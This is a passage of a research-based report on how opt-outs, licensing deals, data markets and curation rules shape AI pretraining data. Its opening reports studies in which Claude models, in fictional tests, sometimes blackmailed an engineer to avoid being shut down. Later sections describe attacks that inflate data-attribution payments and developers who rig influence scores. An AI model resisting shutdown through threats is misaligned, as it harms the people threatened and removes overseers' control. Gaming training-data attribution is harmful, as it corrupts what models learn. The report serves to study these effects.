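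The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between identical runs. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world over many steps.

Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the models to fall back on what pretraining had taught them about AI. Further training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the company's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards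 good results. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment shows that new stories can improve behaviour, but it does not establish that the old ones caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not remove them to see whether it stopped.

Larger tests found weaker effects. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason. On the original scenarios, good examples still led to better choices than bad ones, but the difference was smaller. Realistic conversations and tasks that the model carried out itself showed no consistent difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did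 better. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so the results don't show how the two would combine.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training overrides such documents. They had models of up to 110 billion parameters assign ships to trade routes. Before post-training, one model trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that to 13%. Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect, even when the examples favoured neither motive.

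These results are compatible. The documents have the most influence where later training agrees with them or leaves a choice open, and much less where it contradicts them. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considers pretraining a minority influence on a model's alignment. That view fits the tests by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues better than the one by Tice and colleagues, whose post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's and did not target the behaviour they measured.

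A producer who writes about AI to influence later models could also misjudge the result. After the 164 examples, the model in the shipping experiment retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. It stopped following the charter only when it chose ships.

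## Withdrawal: when reputable publishers block crawlers

A producer can also change what future models learn by keeping its text out of their training data. If accurate writers withdraw and inaccurate ones stay, the corpus gets worse even though nobody has added anything to it. Many news publishers have blocked AI crawlers since 2023. They used to admit crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return, but AI companies send few. Tsuchimoto (2026), in *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代*, puts the number of crawler visits per reader sent back at 1,100 for OpenAI and 42,000 for Anthropic.

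### What a robots.txt file can do

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994. Each entry in the file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. A newspaper can allow a search engine's crawler and disallow GPTBot, which belongs to OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. If a site has no such file, a crawler may assume it can collect everything.

Newer signals let site owners specify how their content may be used, instead of naming crawlers. In 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, introduced Content Signals, which add a line such as "ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets owners attach conditions to a whole site, a page or a single file.

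All of these are requests, and a crawler can ignore them. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that bots comply less as the instructions become stricter, that many rarely check robots.txt, and that some pose as crawlers with more access. However, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) cites a study in which the major AI crawlers that claim to respect robots.txt generally did.

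A robots.txt file covers only one site, so an article remains available wherever someone else has reprinted it. A crawler that reads only this file will also miss objections that owners express elsewhere. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined English image and text pairs from a dataset built on Common Crawl. Of the pairs from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

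The signals carry legal weight in the European Union. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that EU law lets developers mine any content they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means". The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which is known as active blocking. The simplest version checks the name the crawler gives, so it doesn't stop a crawler that gives a false one.

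### Which news sites turn AI crawlers away

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 AI crawlers. The first two rows of the table cover sites that had a robots.txt file. The third row comes from archived files, and the last comes from a separate test in which the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot.

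| | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| AI crawlers named, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Disallow CCBot (May 2025) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refuse to send pages to ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. By January 2024, half did. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025.

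CCBot matters most for open pretraining datasets because so many of them start from Common Crawl. If every site had the same number of pages and CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file, a new crawl would contain 52% of the reputable pages and 97% of the misinformation pages. The ratio of misinformation to reputable pages would be about 1.9 times the ratio without the blocks.

However, the last row of the table shows that misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot as often as reputable ones did, although hardly any of them disallowed it in robots.txt. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both of the Anthropic crawlers tested, only one had matching rules in its file, compared with 230 of 486 reputable sites. Hosting or security services may have blocked the crawlers without the site owners' involvement. Either way, the difference between the two groups in what ClaudeBot could collect is smaller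 than their robots.txt files suggest. The same may be true for CCBot, which the researchers did not test in this way. They also did not examine any training data, so their results do not show what models learned.

### State media in FineWeb

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two pretraining datasets, the English FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, for the websites of state media and found 118 million articles. Their definition of state media covers public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as RT. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from independent ones.

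Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to independent outlets opting out of crawling. The controlled share was about 60% before this second jump. If the number of controlled pages had stayed the same, reaching 93% would have required the number of independent pages to fall by almost 90%.

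The researchers infer the cause from the page counts, and other changes in Common Crawl's coverage may have contributed. They also applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified Voice of America's parent agency as controlled, and American outlets supply more of the English pages than any other country's. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

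State media makes up very little of FineWeb, and its share fell from 0.36% of all pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Combined with the shares above, these figures put controlled outlets at about 0.14% of all pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, and independent ones at about 0.22% and 0.01%. Controlled outlets therefore gained little as a share of the whole corpus, and the balance shifted mainly because the independent share fell. The count leaves out private newspapers and news agencies, so it doesn't show how the balance changed for news in general.

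State media is much more prominent in some languages with little other text online.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%, but it counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, and Waight and colleagues found that most documents with Chinese state wording were on other sites. FineWeb-2 ends in mid-2024, so the late withdrawals in English can't explain the high shares in the table. The shares are high because there is little else to collect, which also makes these languages vulnerable to withdrawal. If the public broadcasters that write in Nynorsk opted out, the dataset would lose about one in 13 of its Nynorsk pages.

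### The market for lemons

Economists call this kind of problem adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, gave the standard account. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on offer gets worse, the price falls, and more owners withdraw.

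The same can happen with text. Suppose five publishers' archives are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to a developer, and each publisher can earn 80% of that value by keeping its archive for paying readers. The developer can't tell the archives apart, so it offers everyone the average, 6. The owners of the best two refuse, because they can earn 8 and 6.4 from readers. The other three archives are worth 4 on average, so the offer drops to 4, and the publisher that can earn 4.8 leaves. At the next offer of 3, the one that can earn 3.2 leaves too. Only the worst archive remains, although every archive was worth more to the developer than its owner could earn from readers.

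Developers pay nothing for most web text, so the owner of a valuable archive has a reason to block crawlers immediately. A propagandist wants to be in the training data and therefore allows them. Suppose eight independent test sites and two manufacturers' sites each publish the same number of pages about hearing aids, and 90% of the test sites' pages are accurate, compared with 30% of the manufacturers'.

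| Test sites remaining | Accurate pages | Manufacturers' share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 0 | 30% | 100% |

Each withdrawal does more damage than the one before. Losing the first two test sites lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, and losing the last two lowers it by 30.

Withdrawal can also attract new strategic text. In the earlier contest for a share of the text, a strategic producer stayed out when there were 100 honest documents, but entered when there were only 50 and produced 29% of the text.

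In Akerlof's used-car market, each departure lowers the price for the sellers who stay and so causes the next one, but a newspaper that lets crawlers in for free doesn't lose money when another newspaper blocks them. Its text may even become more valuable to developers as similar text becomes scarce. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that publishers who restricted access negotiated better licensing deals, although their employer, Cloudflare, sells the tools for restricting it. If scarcity raises what developers will pay, some of the missing text could return under licence.

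### What can replace the missing text

A developer still has the pages that crawlers saved before the blocks. For 2013 to 2025, the English part of the state-media dataset contains 6.35 million pages from British outlets rated independent and 6.67 million from Australian outlets with the same rating, compared with 8.26 million from controlled Russian outlets. Training on every snapshot therefore gives a model a far more even mix than training only on the latest. But if a newspaper blocked crawlers in 2024, the snapshots contain none of its reporting on a war or a drug that first appeared in 2026, and a propaganda network faces the least competition on new subjects. A developer that applies current robots.txt files to old snapshots also loses the earlier articles from publishers that now block crawlers.

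Reweighting can correct the proportions. In the hearing-aid example with four test sites left, training on each of their pages twice would bring accuracy back to 78% and the manufacturers' share back to 20%. But the developer has to know which sites are reliable, and repeating pages can't recover a test result published only by a site that has blocked the crawler.

Licences can bring back the blocked text itself. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) has a higher count, based on deals logged by the analyst Rob Kelly. But it reports that training is becoming less common in those deals, which gives less reason to expect that licences will refill pretraining corpora.

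### Opt-outs set by default

Many opt-outs come from the default settings of hosts and platforms, whereas the argument from adverse selection assumes that publishers with better text choose to leave. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and compared their opt-out signals with the templates that hosting companies and online shop platforms use. In each country, between 0.70% and 3.82% of the sites opted out of AI training, and default settings produced between 15% and 78% of those opt-outs.

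The Czech Republic had the highest opt-out rate, mainly because of Shoptet, a platform for online shops whose default settings disallow AI training. In a sample of 25 shops, the opt-out line appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to its customers' sites in a single update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Opt-outs that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of each platform's sites in the study, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%.

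These defaults apply regardless of a site's quality, so a rise in opt-outs isn't in itself evidence of adverse selection. Sites on a list of popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, which suggests some deliberate choice among large sites, though popular sites aren't necessarily accurate. The totals are probably too low, because Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list.

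Defaults can still favour strategic producers, who have a reason to change them. Suppose that 100 sites about hearing aids belong to people who don't care about training data and five belong to a marketing campaign. A default opt-out applies to 60% of the sites, and only the campaign switches it off. The campaign's share of the available sites rises from 5% to 11%, even though nobody withdrew to protect good text.

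Cloudflare's defaults affect many more sites than Shoptet's. In July 2026, the company announced that from 15 September it would block training crawlers on pages with advertisements for all new domains, unless the owner chose otherwise (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). According to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026), the change also covers free accounts whose owners have never altered the settings. The rule would block crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, such as Googlebot. It is likely to affect newspapers funded by advertising more than propaganda sites funded by a government. These blocks happen in Cloudflare's network and do not appear in robots.txt, so the survey of the five countries does not count them.

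### Charging crawlers in late 2026

Cloudflare has also tried to give publishers an option between open access and a complete block. *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)*, a Cloudflare notice from July 2025, describes a system that lets site owners set a price and choose which crawlers must pay it. The crawler accepts the price as part of its request and pays each time it receives a page. In December 2025 the company added a directory of participating sites for crawlers, but the system remained in private testing. Cloudflare was still promoting it in December 2026.

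Newer schemes mostly charge for the use of text in answers. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) entered beta testing at the end of September. Under this scheme, AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. A companion product in closed testing charges AI agents for each request (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

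The Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit, offers AI companies a single licence covering more than 3,000 media brands and publishers, according to 久遠 (2026) in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo will use the content in AI search. A publisher can join schemes like this and keep blocking the crawlers that collect training data.

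Machine-readable terms are less advanced. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common vocabulary for AI preferences, but the August 2026 draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), states that it does not reflect a working group consensus. More expressive signals already exist but are rare. The TDM Reservation Protocol was the main signal for at most 1.73% of the opt-outs in any of the five countries, while robots.txt rules and Content Signals accounted for more than 93%. Some publishers are turning to contract law instead. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes publishers who have added terms to their websites that permit crawling only for search, and who plan to bill AI companies for any other crawling.

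Charging developers for each page would not by itself stop adverse selection. A newspaper has to charge enough to make up for the readers it may lose, while a propagandist can charge nothing and still achieve their aim. A developer that can't judge accuracy and buys the cheapest pages will end up with more propaganda.

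## Paying for text: licences, data markets and inflated contributions

Some publishers who block crawlers would let them back in for a fee. A developer that pays has to decide how much to offer and how to divide the money among sellers. The amount determines who accepts, and the method of division gives sellers a new rule to exploit. Most of the theory concerns platforms that train an AI on their own members' work, or markets in small datasets, so it applies to pretraining only by analogy.

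### Which creators agree to share

Keinan and Ben-Porat model a content platform that runs its own AI, such as a news site that generates summaries from its contributors' articles. Each creator chooses how good to make their work and how much of it to share with the AI. Users divide their attention among the creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The AI's quality is the total quality of the shared work, multiplied by a measure of how efficiently the AI uses data. The platform moves first, as in other Stackelberg games. It promises to pay a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to the quality of what each one shares.

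Sharing earns a creator a payment but strengthens a competitor. To see which effect is larger, hold everyone's quality fixed and set the data efficiency to 1. Let X be the total quality of all human work and A the AI quality built from the other creators' data. A creator of quality xᵢ who withholds their work gets xᵢ/(X + A) of the revenue from the platform's traffic. If the creator shares, the AI's quality rises to A + xᵢ, and the creator's own traffic and payment together come to

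xᵢ(1 + ρ) / (X + A + xᵢ).

This is more than xᵢ/(X + A) exactly when

ρ > xᵢ / (X + A).

Suppose three creators have qualities of 6, 3 and 1. If the other two are sharing, the best creator joins only if ρ is above 6/(10 + 4), or about 0.43. The thresholds for the others are 3/(10 + 7), or about 0.18, and 1/(10 + 9), or about 0.05. The best creator is the last to join because their work would improve the AI most and they have the most traffic to lose. If the platform offers 30%, only the two weaker creators share, and the AI's quality is 4 instead of 10. This resembles the market for lemons, except that the platform can see exactly how good everyone's work is.

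Suppose the platform offers 50% and nobody is sharing yet. The weakest creator gains by sharing, which makes sharing more attractive to the others. The table gives each creator's income as a percentage of the traffic revenue.

| Who shares | Quality 6 | Quality 3 | Quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Quality 1 | 54.5% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Qualities 1 and 3 | 42.9% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
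| Everyone | 45% | 22.5% | 7.5% |

Each creator gains when they join, but all three end up with a quarter less than they had when nobody shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to the Prisoner's Dilemma. At 50% the comparison is only partial, because the best creator would rather withhold if the others did too. Above 60%, every creator does best by sharing, whatever the others do, but they still lose collectively unless the platform returns all of the AI's revenue.

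In the full model, creators also choose the quality of their work, and a lower ρ gives them less reason to invest in it. For creators whose costs follow a standard form, Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the ρ needed to get everyone to share shrinks towards zero as the number of creators grows. They also prove that total quality falls with ρ when creators are identical. A platform that pays the minimum can therefore get everyone to share, but their work is worse than if it had paid more. In their simulations, a smaller ρ was enough to get everyone to share when the AI was more capable, but the ρ that earned the platform the most was larger. Users in this model come to the platform for human work, so the platform can't let that work decline too far.

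Web publishers are in a different position, because a chatbot doesn't need a newspaper's website to attract users. A large publisher may still have an incentive to withhold its archive if the archive would noticeably improve a competing product. A small site's pages change the model very little, so the site gives up almost nothing by accepting a fee.

### How compensation can cost a creator her customers

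Policymakers, including the European Parliament in a resolution of March 2026, have called for payment and a right to opt out. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of such a policy on a marketplace like Shutterstock, where customers can buy a photographer's picture or generate one with an AI trained on the photographers' work.

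The model has two creators of different quality at opposite ends of a line, with customers' tastes spread evenly between them. A picture is worth less to a customer the further its creator is from that customer's taste, while an AI trained on both creators can match any taste. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's. Creators keep a fixed share of their own sales. If a creator's income doesn't cover the cost of taking part, she leaves and the platform can no longer use her work as training data.

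If the platform uses creators' data without paying for it, it has to keep the weaker creator in business so that it can go on using her data. It therefore prices human work low enough for her to sell some. If the platform compensates creators, she gets a share of the AI's revenue, which is enough to keep her on the platform even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human work and send more customers to the AI.

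The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 customers and two creators, with quality 0.7 and 0.4. Creators get 30% of their own sales. In the second column, they also split 30% of the AI's revenue equally. The cost of taking part is half the maximum at which both creators would stay in a market without AI.

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
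| Price of AI work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's net gain | 0 | 71 |
| Stronger creator's net gain | 28 | 81 |
| Platform's profit | 429 | 389 |
| Customers' net gain | 62 | 3 |
| Total | 519 | 544 |

The weaker creator loses all her customers but is better off. The AI is no better or cheaper than before, and both creators supply data in both cases, so the shift comes entirely from the higher price of human work. The total rises because more customers get something that matches their taste, but the platform charges AI customers everything the match is worth to them. Luo and colleagues prove that compensation has these effects on creators, customers and the total throughout their main model. The platform's profit can rise or fall. In this example the platform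 would choose not to pay, so the second column would occur only if the law required payment. If taking part cost creators enough, the platform would pay voluntarily, because it would otherwise have to cut the price of human work even further to keep the weaker creator.

The platform can divide the money equally or in proportion to how much each creator's data improves the AI. Prices and sales are the same either way, but switching from equal to proportional payment moves about 21 units from the weaker creator to the stronger. In an extension where the weaker creator's data adds much less to the AI, a proportional payment may not cover her costs, while an equal split still does.

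The result depends on the platform setting the price of the creators' work and on the creators being able to withdraw their data. Neither condition usually holds in pretraining, since a developer that licenses a newspaper's archive doesn't set the subscription price, and the newspaper can't remove what a developer has already trained on. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect creators' sales even without compensation. They also hold the quality of the creators' work fixed and leave open whether income from training data would pay for new work as sales decline.

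### Paying producers who want to be in the corpus

In both models, creators lose something when an AI trains on their work. But a hearing-aid maker that wants future AIs to praise its product gains from that training and would give its pages away for free. A developer that pays for each document and can't tell the maker's pages from independent reviews subsidises the maker's marketing.

In the earlier contest for a share of the text, a producer facing 20 honest documents added 24.7 of its own, at a cost of 1 each, and held 55% of the text. If the developer pays 0.5 per document, the producer's net cost halves, so the producer adds 43.2 documents and holds 68% of the text. At a payment of 1 or more, it would publish as many documents as the developer was willing to buy.

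Payment may also attract honest text, such as archives whose owners had withheld them. In this example, payment would have to raise the number of honest documents from 20 to 40 to return the producer's share to 55%. Whether that happens depends on who responds more strongly to money. Someone who can generate pages automatically can respond at once, while an independent tester has to buy and test more hearing aids.

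A flat fee for a named archive removes the incentive to add pages, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. The developer still has to decide what the archive is worth, and a seller who knows how it will be valued can tailor the archive to that method.

### Dividing payment by contribution

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) propose paying sellers according to how much their data improves a prediction. In their main example, shops sell counts of passing customers to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company can't know in advance which shops' data will help, so it bids an amount for each unit of extra accuracy rather than bidding on individual datasets.

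1. The market sets a price, and the buyer submits its forecasting problem and its bid.
2. If the bid is below the price, the market makes the data less useful, for instance by adding noise.
3. The market trains a model on the data and gives the buyer the predictions. The buyer never receives the data and so can't resell it.
4. The buyer pays according to the gain in accuracy, under a formula that makes an honest bid its best response.
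5. The market divides the payment among the sellers.

The last step is difficult because datasets overlap. An obvious rule, paying each seller for the accuracy that would be lost if only their data were removed, fails when two sellers have identical data. Removing either copy changes nothing, so both sellers get nothing even if the data is valuable.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, solves this problem. Imagine the sellers arriving one at a time in random order, with each credited for the improvement their data brings on arrival. A seller's Shapley value is that credit averaged over every possible order. For M sellers, if G(T) is the accuracy from the data of a group T, seller m gets

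Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] · [G(T and m) − G(T)],

where the sum covers every group T that doesn't include m, and |T| is the number of sellers in the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sellers in T arrive before m.

The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the whole amount, gives equal pay for equal contributions, gives nothing to data that never helps, and lets payments for separate tasks add up. If two sellers offer identical data, whoever arrives first gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over the two possible orders.

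Under this rule, a seller can increase her share by copying her data. If one of the two identical sellers offers her dataset a second time under another name, the market counts three identical datasets and gives each 1/3. She now gets 2/3 and her rival 1/3, although the predictions are no better. If she listed her dataset ten times, she would get 10/11.

Web producers who publish many versions of their text do so to change the model, but a seller in this market can gain from copying even if the model stays the same, because the copies take credit from other sellers. Reworded web pages that survive deduplication could take credit in the same way.

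### Payment rules that discourage copying

Agarwal and colleagues penalise similarity by multiplying each dataset's Shapley value by e^(−λS), where S is the sum of its similarities to the other datasets, each scored from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each of the two identical sellers gets 1/(2e), or about 18% of the payment, before any copying. If one seller adds a copy, each of the three datasets gets 1/(3e²), so her total falls to 2/(3e²), or about 9%.

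The penalty reduces what sellers earn even when everyone is honest. In the example, the two sellers together get 37% of the buyer's payment before any copying, and the market doesn't distribute the rest. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out everything and make copying unprofitable. In the example, the market can't detect whether three identical datasets come from two sellers or three. If it treats identical datasets equally and pays out the full amount, a seller who copies their dataset once gets 2/3 of the payment instead of half.

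A developer that licenses text from identifiable companies can count everything a company owns once. It loses this advantage if companies can sell through intermediaries or shell publishers.

In *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) also object that, despite the penalty, a seller may copy data to hurt a rival. In the example, the copying seller loses half of her income, but her rival's falls from 18% to less than 5%. If the sellers were hearing-aid makers competing for customers, the one who copied might accept her loss to weaken the other.

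*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares other ways to calculate contributions. It proves that a seller's total Shapley payment never falls when she adds a copy of her data, assuming that a dataset adds less when the buyer already has more data and that an exact copy adds nothing. As she adds more copies, her total payment approaches what her data would be worth if she were the only seller. This happens because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the datasets could be added, and each copy gives her another chance to come early, when data earns the most credit.

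The Banzhaf value removes this advantage by averaging a seller's contribution over all groups of other sellers, with every group counting equally. Han and colleagues also design a "robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to what data contributes to small groups. The table extends their three-seller example. One seller's data adds 3 when it comes first, 2 on average when one other seller's data is already there, and 1 when both other sellers' data is already there.

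| Extra copies | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Robust Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Under the Banzhaf value, a seller's total payment stays the same when she adds one copy of her data, and further copies reduce it towards zero. But Banzhaf payments don't always add up to what the buyer has paid. Three sellers with identical data would get 1/4 each, which leaves a quarter of the money undistributed, and in other cases the payments add up to more than the buyer has paid. The rule also doesn't stop a seller from copying her data to hurt a rival. If one of two identical sellers adds a copy, she still gets 1/2 in total, while her rival's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

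The robust Shapley value never pays out more than the data is worth in total, but it underpays honest sellers even if their data is unique. Three sellers whose datasets don't overlap would each get about 83% of what their data contributes. The similarity penalty would leave their payments unchanged and take money only from sellers whose data overlaps.

For text, the similarity penalty would also fall on honest writers. Two newspapers that report the same election accurately will produce similar articles, while a site that invents a story will publish something no other site has. A rule that pays for uniqueness could therefore favour the invented story, unless the developer's measure of value includes accuracy.

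A seller might also disguise copies by changing them slightly. Han and colleagues prove that if each altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a group that already contains another copy, k extra copies can raise her payment by at most (k + 1)ε above what exact copies would earn, so she gains little when ε is small. This result depends on the value the copies really add. A penalty based on measured similarity has a further weakness, because a language model can reword a page until a simple measure no longer detects the copy.

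Falconer and colleagues instead change how the market calculates what a model would predict with some of its inputs missing. The usual method guesses the missing values from the remaining inputs, so a copy gets credit for revealing the value of a missing original. Their method borrows from causal inference the distinction between observing an input's value and setting it. Setting one input reveals nothing about the others, so a copy can't earn credit this way. They prove that the resulting payments give sellers no reason to copy, and they also address spiteful sellers. They developed the method for regression models with a fixed list of numerical inputs and demonstrated it on wind power forecasts. A web corpus has no such list, so it isn't clear how to apply the method to pretraining.

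### Inflating a document's estimated influence

All of these rules require the developer to know how well a model would do with different combinations of data. With 30 sellers, there are more than a billion combinations. Agarwal and colleagues instead sample random orders in which the sellers might arrive. This works for small forecasting models but would still require many complete training runs for a language model. A developer that wants to pay by contribution has to estimate each document's influence from a few runs or a single trained model, using techniques called data attribution.

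In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested whether sellers could inflate these estimates. In their payment scheme, the developer evaluates the model on a set of test examples and, for each one, pays a fixed amount to the owners of the 100 training examples with the greatest estimated influence. Sellers contribute new data periodically, so a dishonest seller can learn from one version of the model before contributing to the next. The seller starts with real examples and can make only slight changes to them, because obvious changes would attract attention.

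The researchers tried two kinds of attack. In the first, the seller knows what the developer's data is generally like, trains imitation models on similar data and uses them to choose how to alter the examples for sale. In the second, the seller can only query the existing model, and alters the examples so that the model predicts them badly. The second works because attribution methods tend to assign more influence to unusual examples. Training on an example that the model predicts badly changes the weights more, and the estimate counts that change as a contribution whether or not the example is useful.

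The first attack raised the seller's share of the payments to 206–456% of what the unaltered examples earned, and the second raised it to 185–643%. In the most successful case, the seller supplied 100 of 11,000 images of handwritten digits, and its share rose from 1.0% to 6.3%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so a seller has to choose the changes carefully.

Most of these tests used small image classifiers. The closest to pretraining used NanoGPT, a small language model, trained on the works of Shakespeare. The seller supplied 20 of the 6,274 training examples and raised its share of the payments from 0.35% to 0.92%. For 39% of the test passages, more of the seller's examples reached the top 100 than before the changes, and for 15%, fewer did. This shows that the problem isn't limited to images. In a corpus of trillions of words, a single seller's documents would be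 a much smaller fraction, which could make an attack harder, but attribution for a large model has to rely on rougher estimates, which could make it easier.

A fixed payment for the most influential examples encourages manipulation near the cut-off, as a sharp threshold does in a quality filter. A payment that rose gradually with estimated influence would avoid this, but it would depend on estimates for documents with little influence, and Wang and colleagues note that these estimates are the least reliable.

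The developer that calculates the payments can cheat too. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a developer that colludes with some of its sellers. The developer trains a slightly different model, chosen so that the favoured sellers' examples score higher, but leaves the data unchanged and calculates the influence scores correctly. The researchers tested this on simple classifiers trained on image features from three datasets, trying to make randomly chosen training examples each the most influential in their dataset. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the examples, depending on the dataset, while keeping the model's accuracy within 3 percentage points of the honest model's. When they allowed a larger loss of accuracy, the success rate reached 94% on one dataset. They also prove that some examples' scores can't be manipulated, whatever model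 the developer chooses.

Publishers therefore have to trust the developer's account of what their text contributed, just as publishers in Cloudflare's Pay Per Use scheme rely on AI companies to report when they have used an article. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test examples could detect scores that a developer had made up. But if the developer trained the model to produce those scores, the auditor would need access to the training process or its logs.

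## Curation and weighting rules that resist strategic text

A developer can't stop producers from writing strategic text, but it can choose rules that limit how much the text affects the model. The options range from dropping all filters to checking who could have written each passage. Every rule changes what a producer gains by publishing, so a rule that works on today's web may fail once producers adapt.

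### Training without a filter

If a developer doesn't filter its data, writers have no filter to game, and the developer keeps the honest pages that a strict threshold would reject. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the usual objection, that junk makes models worse, and found that whether it holds depends on computing power. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

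Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long they trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The researchers then added junk to the sample. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. Adding real documents with their words shuffled even helped a 330-million-parameter model, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one, and in that case the model was still improving when training stopped.

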